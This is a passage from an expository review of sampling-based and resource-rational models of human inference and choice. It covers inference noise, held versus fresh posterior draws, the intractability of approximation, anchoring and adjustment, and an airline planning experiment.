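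Suppose the exact log odds are 1.2 after 4 cards on one trial and after 16 cards that conflict more on another. An agent that computes the exact posterior and then draws one hypothesis chooses the better deck 77% of the time on both trials. An agent with an inference error of 0.5 per card chooses it 88% of the time after 4 cards and 73% after 16. The results therefore count against the simplest few-sample account, in which people update exactly and draw only when they choose. Drawing more samples would make the choices of an agent that updates exactly less variable, but for a given posterior their variability still would not grow with the number of cards.

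Sampling during the updates, however, can produce noise that accumulates. For example, a particle filter might start with five particles for each of two decks and resample after every card. If the cards are uninformative, an exact learner stays at 50%, but the filter's share of particles for one deck drifts at random, with a standard deviation of 0.29 after 4 cards and 0.45 after 16. Drugowitsch and colleagues attribute the noise they measured to the limited precision of neural computation, but repeated sampling can also produce noise that grows with the number of cards, so this growth alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

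In reward learning, inference noise also affects later choices. Suppose a learner keeps an estimate V of an option's reward and, after a reward r, updates it to V + α(r − V) + η, where η is a random error. With α = 0.3, 70% of this error remains after the learner chooses the option once more, and 34% remains after the learner chooses it three more times. If the learner avoids the option, the whole error remains. Softmax noise affects later choices only by changing which outcome the learner sees.

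Learning noise and choice noise can also change in opposite directions. In *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*, people chose more variably but updated their estimates more precisely in one of three learning conditions than in the other two. A model with only one kind of noise could not represent both changes. This result separates the two kinds of noise but, like the card experiment, does not show whether the learning noise comes from sampling.

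### The same evidence twice

An agent that follows a fixed but incorrect rule can look noisy to a researcher who does not know the rule. Suppose someone departs from the exact Bayesian answer on 20% of card sequences. If the departures are random, independent and equally likely on every sequence, two answers to the same sequence will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If they come from a fixed rule, the two answers will always agree.

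In their third experiment, Drugowitsch and colleagues showed every sequence twice, far enough apart that participants did not know about the repetition. Consistent biases, such as giving too much weight to recent cards, explained about a third of the departures from exact inference (33% with two decks and 37% with three). The other two thirds varied from one presentation to the next. This test measures how much of the variability is random, but it cannot identify sampling as the cause, because drawing new samples each time and other independent errors both make people inconsistent.

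A theory of costly inference shows how a deterministic agent can appear random. Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues (2021), in *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference*, consider an agent that uses more mental resources to hold a more precise belief. Instead of the exact posterior P, it adopts the distribution P̂ that minimizes

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat P \,\|\, P) + \lambda \int \hat P(\theta)\log \hat P(\theta)\,d\theta$$

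The first term measures the distance from the exact posterior and the second the precision of the belief. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1+λ) log P̂ = log P plus a constant, and therefore

$$\hat P(\theta) \propto P(\theta)^{1/(1+\lambda)}$$

This is posterior exponentiation again, but with an exponent below one that flattens the belief itself. Acerbi and colleagues estimated exponents above one that described how answers vary, so an agent could have both kinds of exponent.

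Because the flattened belief becomes the next prior, the agent gradually discounts old observations. With λ = 0.25, the latest coin flip counts as 0.8 of an observation, the one before as 0.64, and all past flips together as at most 4. Starting from a uniform prior, three heads followed by one tail give an estimated probability of heads of 0.59, while one tail followed by three heads gives 0.68. Exact updating gives 0.67 in both cases. If we fitted an exact Bayesian model with choice noise to this agent, we would mistake these order effects for randomness. Showing the agent the same sequence again would reveal the error, because it would give the same answer.

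Prat-Carrabin and colleagues present this as a theoretical possibility and do not claim that it fits people's behavior better than other models. A related paper, *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction*, points out that people would also discount old evidence in a similar way if they believed the world was changing. We therefore cannot infer from recency alone that precise beliefs take effort, and recency can occur without sampling.

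### Samples that resemble one another

All the sampling agents above, apart from the particle filter, draw independently from the posterior at each choice. In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023) argue that this is unrealistic because ideas that come to mind in succession tend to be similar. In their model, someone glimpses 24 dots and then samples possible numbers of dots, each related to the last. If asked whether there were more than 25, the person gives the answer that most of the samples support. Their confidence is the share of samples that agree with the answer, and their response time depends on how many samples they drew. For a numerical estimate, they can report the average of the samples or the latest one.

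Correlation between samples makes their number, D, hard to estimate from accuracy. If successive draws have a correlation of 0.8, the average of ten draws varies as much as the average of 1.8 independent ones. If we assumed the draws were independent, we would therefore estimate D at about two. Response times could help, since drawing ten samples should take longer than drawing two, but only if we know how long each sample takes.

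Autocorrelation also predicts that answers given close together will be more similar than answers given far apart. This fits Vul and Pashler's results for second guesses after three weeks, although memory of the first guess could also explain them. Stable differences in belief would also make each person's answers similar to one another, but would not by themselves make that similarity fade over time.

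The main support for the model is that one process accounts for patterns in choices, estimates, confidence intervals, confidence, probability judgments and response times. Zhu and colleagues aimed to explain these patterns qualitatively, not to fit one task in full detail. They take the evidence for computational noise as a reason to favor sampling over exact probabilistic models, but the experiments on inference noise described above do not show that the noise comes from sampling.

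### Why holding a draw can raise the likelihood

A fully correlated sampler keeps the same draw from one choice to the next. The few-sample planner in the airline task keeps its draws for a whole route, which can greatly improve its fit for reasons that have little to do with the posterior.

Let w_j be the probability of drawing hypothesis j, and let c₁, …, c_T be a person's choices in one problem. If the agent draws one hypothesis and holds it, the probability of the whole path of choices is

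$$P_{\text{held}} = \sum_j w_j \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(c_t \mid j, \text{past outcomes})$$

If it makes a fresh draw for each choice from the same weights, the probability is

$$P_{\text{fresh}} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \sum_j w_j\, P(c_t \mid j, \text{past outcomes})$$

Suppose two equally weighted hypotheses each favor a different option throughout ten trials, and a person picks one option at random and keeps choosing it. Under the held-draw model, only the first choice is random, so the sequence has a probability of 0.5 (log-likelihood −0.7). Under the fresh-draw model, all ten choices are random, so the probability is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001 (log-likelihood −6.9). Over ten such problems, holding the draw improves the fit by 62 log-likelihood units without adding a parameter, so the usual complexity penalties do not reduce this advantage.

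But a person who sticks with an option out of habit, or who likes one airline's name, would produce the same path. The next table adds noise to the comparison. The held-draw agent departs from its favored option on 10% of trials, and the habitual agent starts at random and then repeats its last choice 90% of the time. We leave out any effect of outcomes.

| Ten choices between A and B | Fresh draws | Held draw | Habit |
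|---|---|---|---|
| A every time | 0.001 | 0.174 | 0.194 |
| A, with a single B on the fifth trial | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.002 |
| A five times, then B five times | 0.001 | 0.000006 | 0.022 |

When the person never switches, both persistent models fit much better than the fresh-draw model. Occasional switches help tell the two persistent models apart, because after a slip the held-draw agent usually returns to its favored option, while the habitual agent tends to continue with the new one.

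The contrast is less clear in a bandit problem, because an agent with a held prior also learns from outcomes. In the airline task, for example, it may leave an airline for good after several delays. But it should leave mainly after bad outcomes, whereas a pure habit would not depend on outcomes.

### Separating a held draw from a habit

One test is to compare the few-sample model with a held draw that is unrelated to the posterior. Suppose the posterior gives A a weight of 0.8, and people do pick A at the start of 80% of problems, B at the start of the rest, and then hold their choice for ten trials. The expected log-likelihoods per problem are

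- −5.00 for fresh draws from the posterior,
- −0.69 for a held choice made by tossing a coin, and
- −0.50 for a held draw from the posterior.

The coin toss gives 96% of the improvement over fresh draws, so a large gain from holding the draw is almost no evidence that people drew it from the posterior. The relevant evidence is the remaining 0.19 per problem, or 1.9 over ten problems.

A difference this small makes model recovery important. In a recovery test, researchers simulate choices from each candidate model, fit all the candidates to the simulated data, and count how often the model that generated the data fits best. Drugowitsch and colleagues did this for perceptual, inference and choice noise, and confirmed that their method could identify the source.

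In the ten problems above, the posterior model fits better when a person starts with A in at least seven. A person who draws from the posterior falls short of this 12% of the time, and a person who tosses a coin reaches it 17% of the time. Ten problems are therefore too few to classify individuals reliably, though data from many people could still show which model describes more of them. A recovery test that simulated only fresh and held draws would miss this difficulty because it would include no data generated by a habit.

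Researchers could also let the agent redraw within a problem, so that before each choice it draws again with probability c and otherwise keeps its last draw. If the two options have equal weights, redrawing is indistinguishable from a habit, because the agent repeats its last choice with probability 1 − c/2 whichever option it chose. With a weight of 0.8 on A and c = 0.2, it switches after 4% of its A choices and 16% of its B choices. A habit that ignores value would produce equal switching rates. A habit combined with a preference for A could produce some asymmetry, but only redrawing requires the ratio of the two rates to follow the posterior odds, here four to one, as they change with new evidence.

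An experiment could try to break a habit of pressing the same key, without changing the evidence, by moving the options to new positions on the screen. This should not disrupt a held hypothesis about which airline is best. A few-sample planner should make a new draw when a new route starts, whereas a traveller who prefers one airline would carry that preference across routes.

The models should combine decision strategies with other sources of noise. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* recommends testing each decision strategy with and without computational imprecision, because both Bayesian and heuristic decision makers can make errors. For the airline task, this would mean fitting exact and few-sample planners with and without inference noise, and giving both the same tendency to repeat choices. If only the few-sample planner had this tendency, it might fit best because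 it was the only model that could represent a habit.

A held hypothesis also affects judgments other than the choice it was drawn for, as the patterns of answers in Goodman and colleagues' categorization experiments illustrated. Researchers could ask airline travellers to estimate every airline's on-time rate, or to choose again when their favorite is unavailable. If a traveller is using one sampled prior, these answers should agree with that prior and with the outcomes on the route. A mere habit of choosing Ascend would not predict whether the traveller ranks Summit above DynaAir.

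## Does drawing few samples save computation, and do people draw more when it pays?

Acting on one sampled prior is resource-rational only if it gives the best balance of reward and computation that the traveller can achieve. An experiment showing that the traveller acts this way would not be enough to establish that. Drawing a sample would also have to take less computation than using the whole posterior, and the traveller should draw more samples when errors lose more reward or delay matters less. Sampling is not guaranteed to save computation, because drawing from a posterior can be as hard as computing it. There is better evidence that people adjust their effort to incentives, but most of it concerns how long they think, not how many hypotheses they sample.

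### Approximation can be as hard as exact inference

Many researchers who propose Bayesian models of the mind accept that exact inference would take too long, but argue that people approximate it. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011), in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, object that this argument often has no mathematical basis. Their example is the search for the most probable explanation. An agent has a set of hypotheses, each true or false, and a network describing how they depend on one another and on the evidence. The agent must find the combination of truth values with the highest posterior probability. With 20 hypotheses there are about a million combinations, and with 40 about a trillion.

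This problem is NP-hard, which means that a method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve a large class of other problems. Nobody has found a fast method for those problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. It is also NP-hard to find a combination whose probability is close to the highest, or one whose probability reaches a fixed threshold, however low.

These results concern finding a good explanation, but they are also relevant to drawing one at random. If one combination has a posterior probability of 0.5, ten exact draws would include it 99.9% of the time, so a fast exact sampler would also find probable explanations quickly. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) describes approximation by sampling as intractable in general.

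Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* notes, however, that under reasonable assumptions some distributions are easy to sample but hard to compute. For example, a person can simulate one possible future step by step without working out the probability of any complete future. Sampling usually becomes difficult when the samples must also agree with evidence the person has already observed.

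Sampling algorithms nevertheless often run quickly and give good answers. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that this happens only on some inputs, whereas the psychological model is meant to cover all of them. They recommend stating which inputs the model covers and proving that the computation is tractable for those. For example, the most probable explanation is easy to find when the network has bounded tree width, which roughly means that it is connected almost like a tree. If 20 true-or-false hypotheses form a chain in which each depends only on its neighbors, an exact method can compare four combinations at each of the 19 links instead of about a million combinations overall.

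But such a restriction also makes exact inference easy, which removes much of the reason to sample. The case for a few-sample model depends on problems where sampling is fast and exact computation is slow, and Kwisthout (2016) notes that researchers know less about what makes approximate inference tractable than about what makes exact inference tractable.

### Searching by comparison

Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, accept that an agent able to draw from the exact posterior would already have solved the problem that sampling is supposed to avoid. Bayes' rule gives each hypothesis a score, its prior probability times the probability of the evidence under it. To turn scores into probabilities, an agent must divide by their sum over all hypotheses, and there may be far too many to list. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that produce a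 sequence of related samples, avoids the sum. The version that Dasgupta and colleagues use has four steps:

1. Start with some hypothesis h.
2. Propose a small random change, which gives a new hypothesis h′.
3. Move to h′ with the probability below, and otherwise stay at h.
4. Repeat from step 2.

$$P(\text{move}) = \min\left[1,\ \frac{P(d\mid h')\,P(h')}{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}\right]$$

If the new hypothesis is more probable than the current one, the agent always moves to it. If it is half as probable, the agent moves half the time. The agent needs only the ratio of the two scores, and the sum cancels in that ratio. After enough steps, the share of time the agent spends at each hypothesis approaches the posterior probability of that hypothesis, wherever the agent started.

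This does not refute the intractability objection, because "enough steps" can mean a very large number of steps. If two good explanations differ in many details and every mixture of them is a thousand times less probable than either, a search that changes one detail at a time will rarely get from one to the other. The search is reliably fast only if the agent stops it before the guarantee applies, and the answer then depends on where the search started.

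### When to stop searching

The earlier discussion of anchoring described this dependence in outline. Lieder and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, work out how long an efficient agent should continue. If the search starts at an anchor a, the correct value is x, and each step leaves a fraction r of the remaining bias, the average estimate after t steps is approximately

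$$\mathbb{E}[\hat x_t] \approx a\,r^t + (1-r^t)\,x$$

Each step takes the same time but removes less bias than the one before, so eventually another step isn't worth the time. Suppose the anchor is 10 minutes too high, each step removes 20% of the remaining bias, and the time one step takes is as bad for the agent as half a minute of error. If we count only the error from the anchor, the agent should choose the number of steps t that minimizes 10 × 0.8^t + 0.5t.

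| Condition | Best number of steps | Share of the anchor's bias that remains |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 7 | 21% |
| Time costs twice as much | 4 | 41% |
| Errors cost twice as much | 10 | 11% |

Removing 95% of the bias would take 14 steps, twice as many as the agent should take in the first condition. The result also affects Vul and colleagues' analysis of how many samples to draw, which treats each exact sample as one unit of time. If a single nearly unbiased sample takes 14 steps, an efficient agent may prefer to stop halfway and act on a biased one. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) had already found that decisions can be reasonably accurate long before the search has converged.

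The agent in this model does not know how far the anchor is from the correct value, so it chooses the number of steps in advance to suit the mix of problems it usually meets. The remaining bias therefore grows in proportion to that distance.

A question can also supply the starting point. Dasgupta and colleagues told people that a photograph contained one object, such as a table, and asked them to judge the probability that it also contained an object beginning with C. Their estimates rose when the question mentioned "a chair, a curtain, or any other object" beginning with C, and fell when it mentioned a cow and a canoe, although all three questions ask for the same probability. In the model, a search that starts at "chair" stays for a while among likely objects beginning with C, while one that starts at "cow" soon moves to more plausible objects, many of which begin with other letters. The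 difference between the estimates would disappear if the search continued long enough.

When people update a belief repeatedly, they naturally start from their previous belief. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes a sampling model in which stopping early then leads them to repeat their last prediction, while starting from an external value biases the new prediction toward that value. *The samplr package*, which uses work by Bruckner and colleagues as a case study, reports that both biases are more prominent in children and older adults. Sampling is harder to distinguish from habit under this model, because an agent that samples but stops early also repeats itself. Fitting a separate tendency to repeat choices could therefore misattribute part of the effect of sampling to habit.

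### Reusing earlier inferences

Another way to save computation is to reuse the results of earlier inferences. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2017), in *Amortized Hypothesis Generation*, asked 84 people pairs of questions, each pair about one photograph. The first question might ask for the probability that the photograph contained an object beginning with C, and the second for an object beginning with C or R. Sometimes the first question, but never the second, mentioned examples. Unlikely examples, such as a cow and a canoe, lowered people's answers to both questions. Likely examples raised answers to the first question but had no significant overall effect on the second.

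People could reuse the samples themselves or only a summary of them, such as the probability they had just reported. A second experiment, with 80 people, tested which they reuse by having participants remember a string of digits during one of the two questions, which should make them draw fewer samples for it. If people reuse samples, drawing fewer for the first question should weaken its influence on the second. If they reuse a summary, the summary will be more biased, and its influence should grow. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that people store summaries.

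The carry-over shows that people did not answer the second question from scratch, but they may not have produced the first answer by sampling. Someone who remembered the first number and adjusted it upward would show a similar effect. Reuse reduces average computation only if later questions resemble earlier ones, and it does not make the first inference easier.

### What the airline planner saves

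The airline task is a series of related problems of this kind, and its planners carry a summary, the hyper-posterior, from one route to the next. Khosravi and colleagues found that BRMDP(1), which draws one candidate prior per route, predicted their 305 participants' choices better than either MetaDP, which uses the whole hyper-posterior, or the planner that ignores earlier routes. As D, the number of candidate priors drawn, increased, the fit worsened and the planner needed more choice noise to resemble people. The pattern held with other priors, shorter planning horizons and softmax noise. They interpret a small D as a way to reduce computation.

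The model only partly supports this interpretation. Like MetaDP, BRMDP(1) updates the weights of all 125 candidates exactly and solves a recursion with 15,015 action values for a full route. It skips only the averaging over candidates during planning.

With the priors in the main analysis, MetaDP needs only each airline's average prior mean, which takes 3 × 125 = 375 multiplications at the start of the route. After that, its plan takes the same computation as BRMDP(1)'s. Drawing one candidate therefore saves only those multiplications, which equal roughly 2% of the number of action values to compute. If MetaDP instead computed every action value separately under each candidate, it would need about 1.9 million values, 125 times as many as BRMDP(1).

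The saving shrinks further if all candidates start with equal weights. Because the probability of a route's results is a product of one factor per airline, Bayes' rule can then update each airline's five possible means separately, which requires 15 weights instead of 125. With ten airlines, it would require 50 weights instead of almost ten million, so sampling is hardly necessary for this part of the problem. Equal starting weights are an example of the restrictions Kwisthout and colleagues recommend looking for, which make exact inference easy.

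The recursion takes much more computation, and BRMDP(1) solves it in full. The experiment paid half a cent for each on-time flight, and participants earned about $8 an hour, or 0.22 cents a second. Thinking that raised the chance of an on-time flight by ten percentage points would therefore be worth about a quarter of a second of pay, unless it also improved later choices. At these rates, an efficient traveller would probably cut back on looking ahead before trying to save 375 multiplications, though people may also care about doing well for its own sake.

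BRMDP(1) may still describe what travellers do, even if the computation it saves does not explain why they do it. A traveller could save more computation by never computing the hyper-posterior. For example, they could keep one candidate and occasionally compare it with another that changes a single airline's mean, using what they remember of that airline's record. This search would tend to keep the same candidate from one route to the next, whereas BRMDP(1) draws independently from the current hyper-posterior for every route.

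### Do people think longer when it pays?

The most direct test comes from *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues, 2018), which varied the penalties for time and error separately. Participants studied ten earlier bus departures, then saw when a person had arrived at the stop and predicted when that person's bus would leave. Each prediction earned up to 100 points. Depending on the condition, participants lost either 0 or 30 points per second and either 0 or 10 points per unit of error. Every participant took part in all four conditions.

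The experimenters estimated how far each person's predictions moved from a starting point toward the actual departure time. In the first experiment (24 people in the analysis), participants chose their own starting point. In the second (43 people), they first judged whether the bus would leave before or after a given time.

| Condition | Adjustment, own starting point | Adjustment, given starting point |
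|---|---|---|
| Errors costly, time free | 58% | 44% |
| Errors free, time free | 44% | 30% |
| Errors costly, time costly | 43% | 32% |
| Errors free, time costly | 20% | 25% |

Adjustments were larger when errors were costly and smaller when time was costly, as the model predicts. If each step closes the same share of the remaining distance, these percentages imply that people took about four times as many steps in the first condition as in the last when they chose their own starting point, and about twice as many when the experimenters gave them one.

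Three features of the results limit what we can infer about the process.

- Departure times were partly random, so even ideal predictions would vary less than the actual times, and this method would report an incomplete adjustment. The differences between conditions are better evidence than the percentages themselves.
- In the example scenario, the two given times were about 20 minutes apart. If people had started from them and adjusted by 30%, their predictions should have differed by about 14 minutes. They differed by two.
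- When errors were free and time was costly, the way to earn the most points was to click anywhere at once. People still adjusted by 20% or more, so they either cared about accuracy for its own sake or did not fully adapt to the payoffs.

Lieder and colleagues also note that they tested only two penalties for time and two for error, so they could not tell whether people adjust gradually or switch between a fast and a slow way of thinking.

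Other studies varied how uncertain people were. Dasgupta and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Hamrick, Smith, Griffiths and Vul on mental simulation, which found that people generated more hypotheses when they were more uncertain. This is consistent with sampling, but an agent can behave this way without weighing the benefit of another sample against the computation it takes. For example, an agent that always samples until one of two answers has two more samples than the other will draw more when its samples disagree. It needs 2.4 samples on average when the better answer has a posterior probability of 0.9, and 4 when both answers are equally probable.

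Dasgupta and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that time pressure and memory load also reduce the number of hypotheses people generate. Their own experiments only partly confirmed the predicted effects of pressure and load on judgment. Pressure and load can prevent people from drawing more samples, so people who draw fewer have not necessarily decided that more would be a waste of time.

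Khosravi and colleagues cite Callaway and colleagues (2022), among others, as evidence that people adapt their planning effort to the task by pruning their search, simplifying the problem or choosing how far to look ahead. This supports the general idea that people think efficiently, but planning depth does not measure D, because an agent can look further ahead while still using one posterior sample.

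### Keeping more possibilities when they are useful

A study of perception comes closer to varying the number of possibilities people use. In *Beyond Suboptimality* (Lee, Turek and Tanrıkulu, 2025), people looked at 49 circles in four colors for half a second, then chose the most common color from two or four options. In the first experiment, one color appeared on 16 circles and each of the others on 11. Earlier work by Yeon and Rahnev found that people seemed to keep only the color that looked most common. Someone who did this and mistook green for the most common color would have to guess when asked to choose between white and red.

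Lee and colleagues argue that this strategy may have been efficient in the earlier task because the most common color was always among the options. They added trials without that color, which gave people a reason to remember the others. Across three experiments that increasingly required this information, the best-fitting model changed from one that keeps the top color to one that keeps the top two, and then to one that keeps all four. If this pattern is right, people seemed to remember only one color in the earlier task because of how it rewarded them, rather than because of a fixed limit of the mind.

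The first experiment contributes little to the pattern. The one-color model fit its 30 participants best, but the average differences in fit were smaller than the threshold Lee and colleagues use for a clear preference. Unlike a posterior sampler, the models also keep the strongest possibilities instead of drawing them at random. Still, the study is relevant to few-sample models, because an experiment in which one hypothesis is enough cannot show that people are unable to use more.

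The four conditions of the airline experiment differed only in the airlines' on-time rates. The number of flights and the bonus per flight stayed the same, so the experiment did not vary the penalty for spending time on computation or for making errors. Khosravi and colleagues report that a small D fitted best across these conditions, but that result could reflect either an efficient choice or a fixed way of thinking.

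### Can some cost justify any behavior?

If researchers decide how much time or effort thinking takes after seeing the behavior, they can make almost any strategy look efficient. Bates, Sims and Jacobs raised a version of this objection in their commentary on Lieder and Griffiths, and the two-answer problem illustrates it. With equal gains and losses, averaged over all posterior probabilities, three samples are best when acting takes between 9 and 25 times as long as drawing one sample. If a person takes two seconds to act and seems to draw three samples, we can call this optimal by assuming that each sample takes between 0.08 and 0.22 seconds. If the person had drawn five, we could have called that optimal by assuming between 0.04 and 0.08 seconds, so neither conclusion tests whether the person draws the optimal number.

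We can test the estimate by using it to predict behavior in a different task. Suppose the person draws three samples, and their sampling time stays the same. If we remove the penalty for errors, they should draw only one. If we restore the penalty and make each action take six seconds, they should draw five or seven. A person who drew three in every version would not be adapting efficiently. The test constrains the theory only if researchers hold sampling time fixed across tasks and estimate D without assuming efficiency.

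Different costs can also lead to opposite predictions. Prat-Carrabin and colleagues compared the cost of holding a precise belief, described in the previous section, with a cost of believing that the world is unpredictable. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, with the cost weight λ set to 0.25 in both cases, their formulas imply that people's estimates average about 0.57 in the long run under the first cost, which understates the coin's bias, and 0.63 under the second, which exaggerates it.

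*Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* compared the two costs with people's behavior. Participants watched lightning strike one of two rods 200 times and then predicted the next 200 strikes. The probability of a strike on a given rod varied between blocks, from 0.05 to 0.95. At every probability, people were more likely to predict the outcome that had just occurred, which both costs can explain. But certain earlier strikes tended to make them less likely to predict the same rod, and only the cost of precision reproduced this pattern. Every trial lasted 1.25 seconds, so the experiment could not show whether people would form more precise beliefs with more time.
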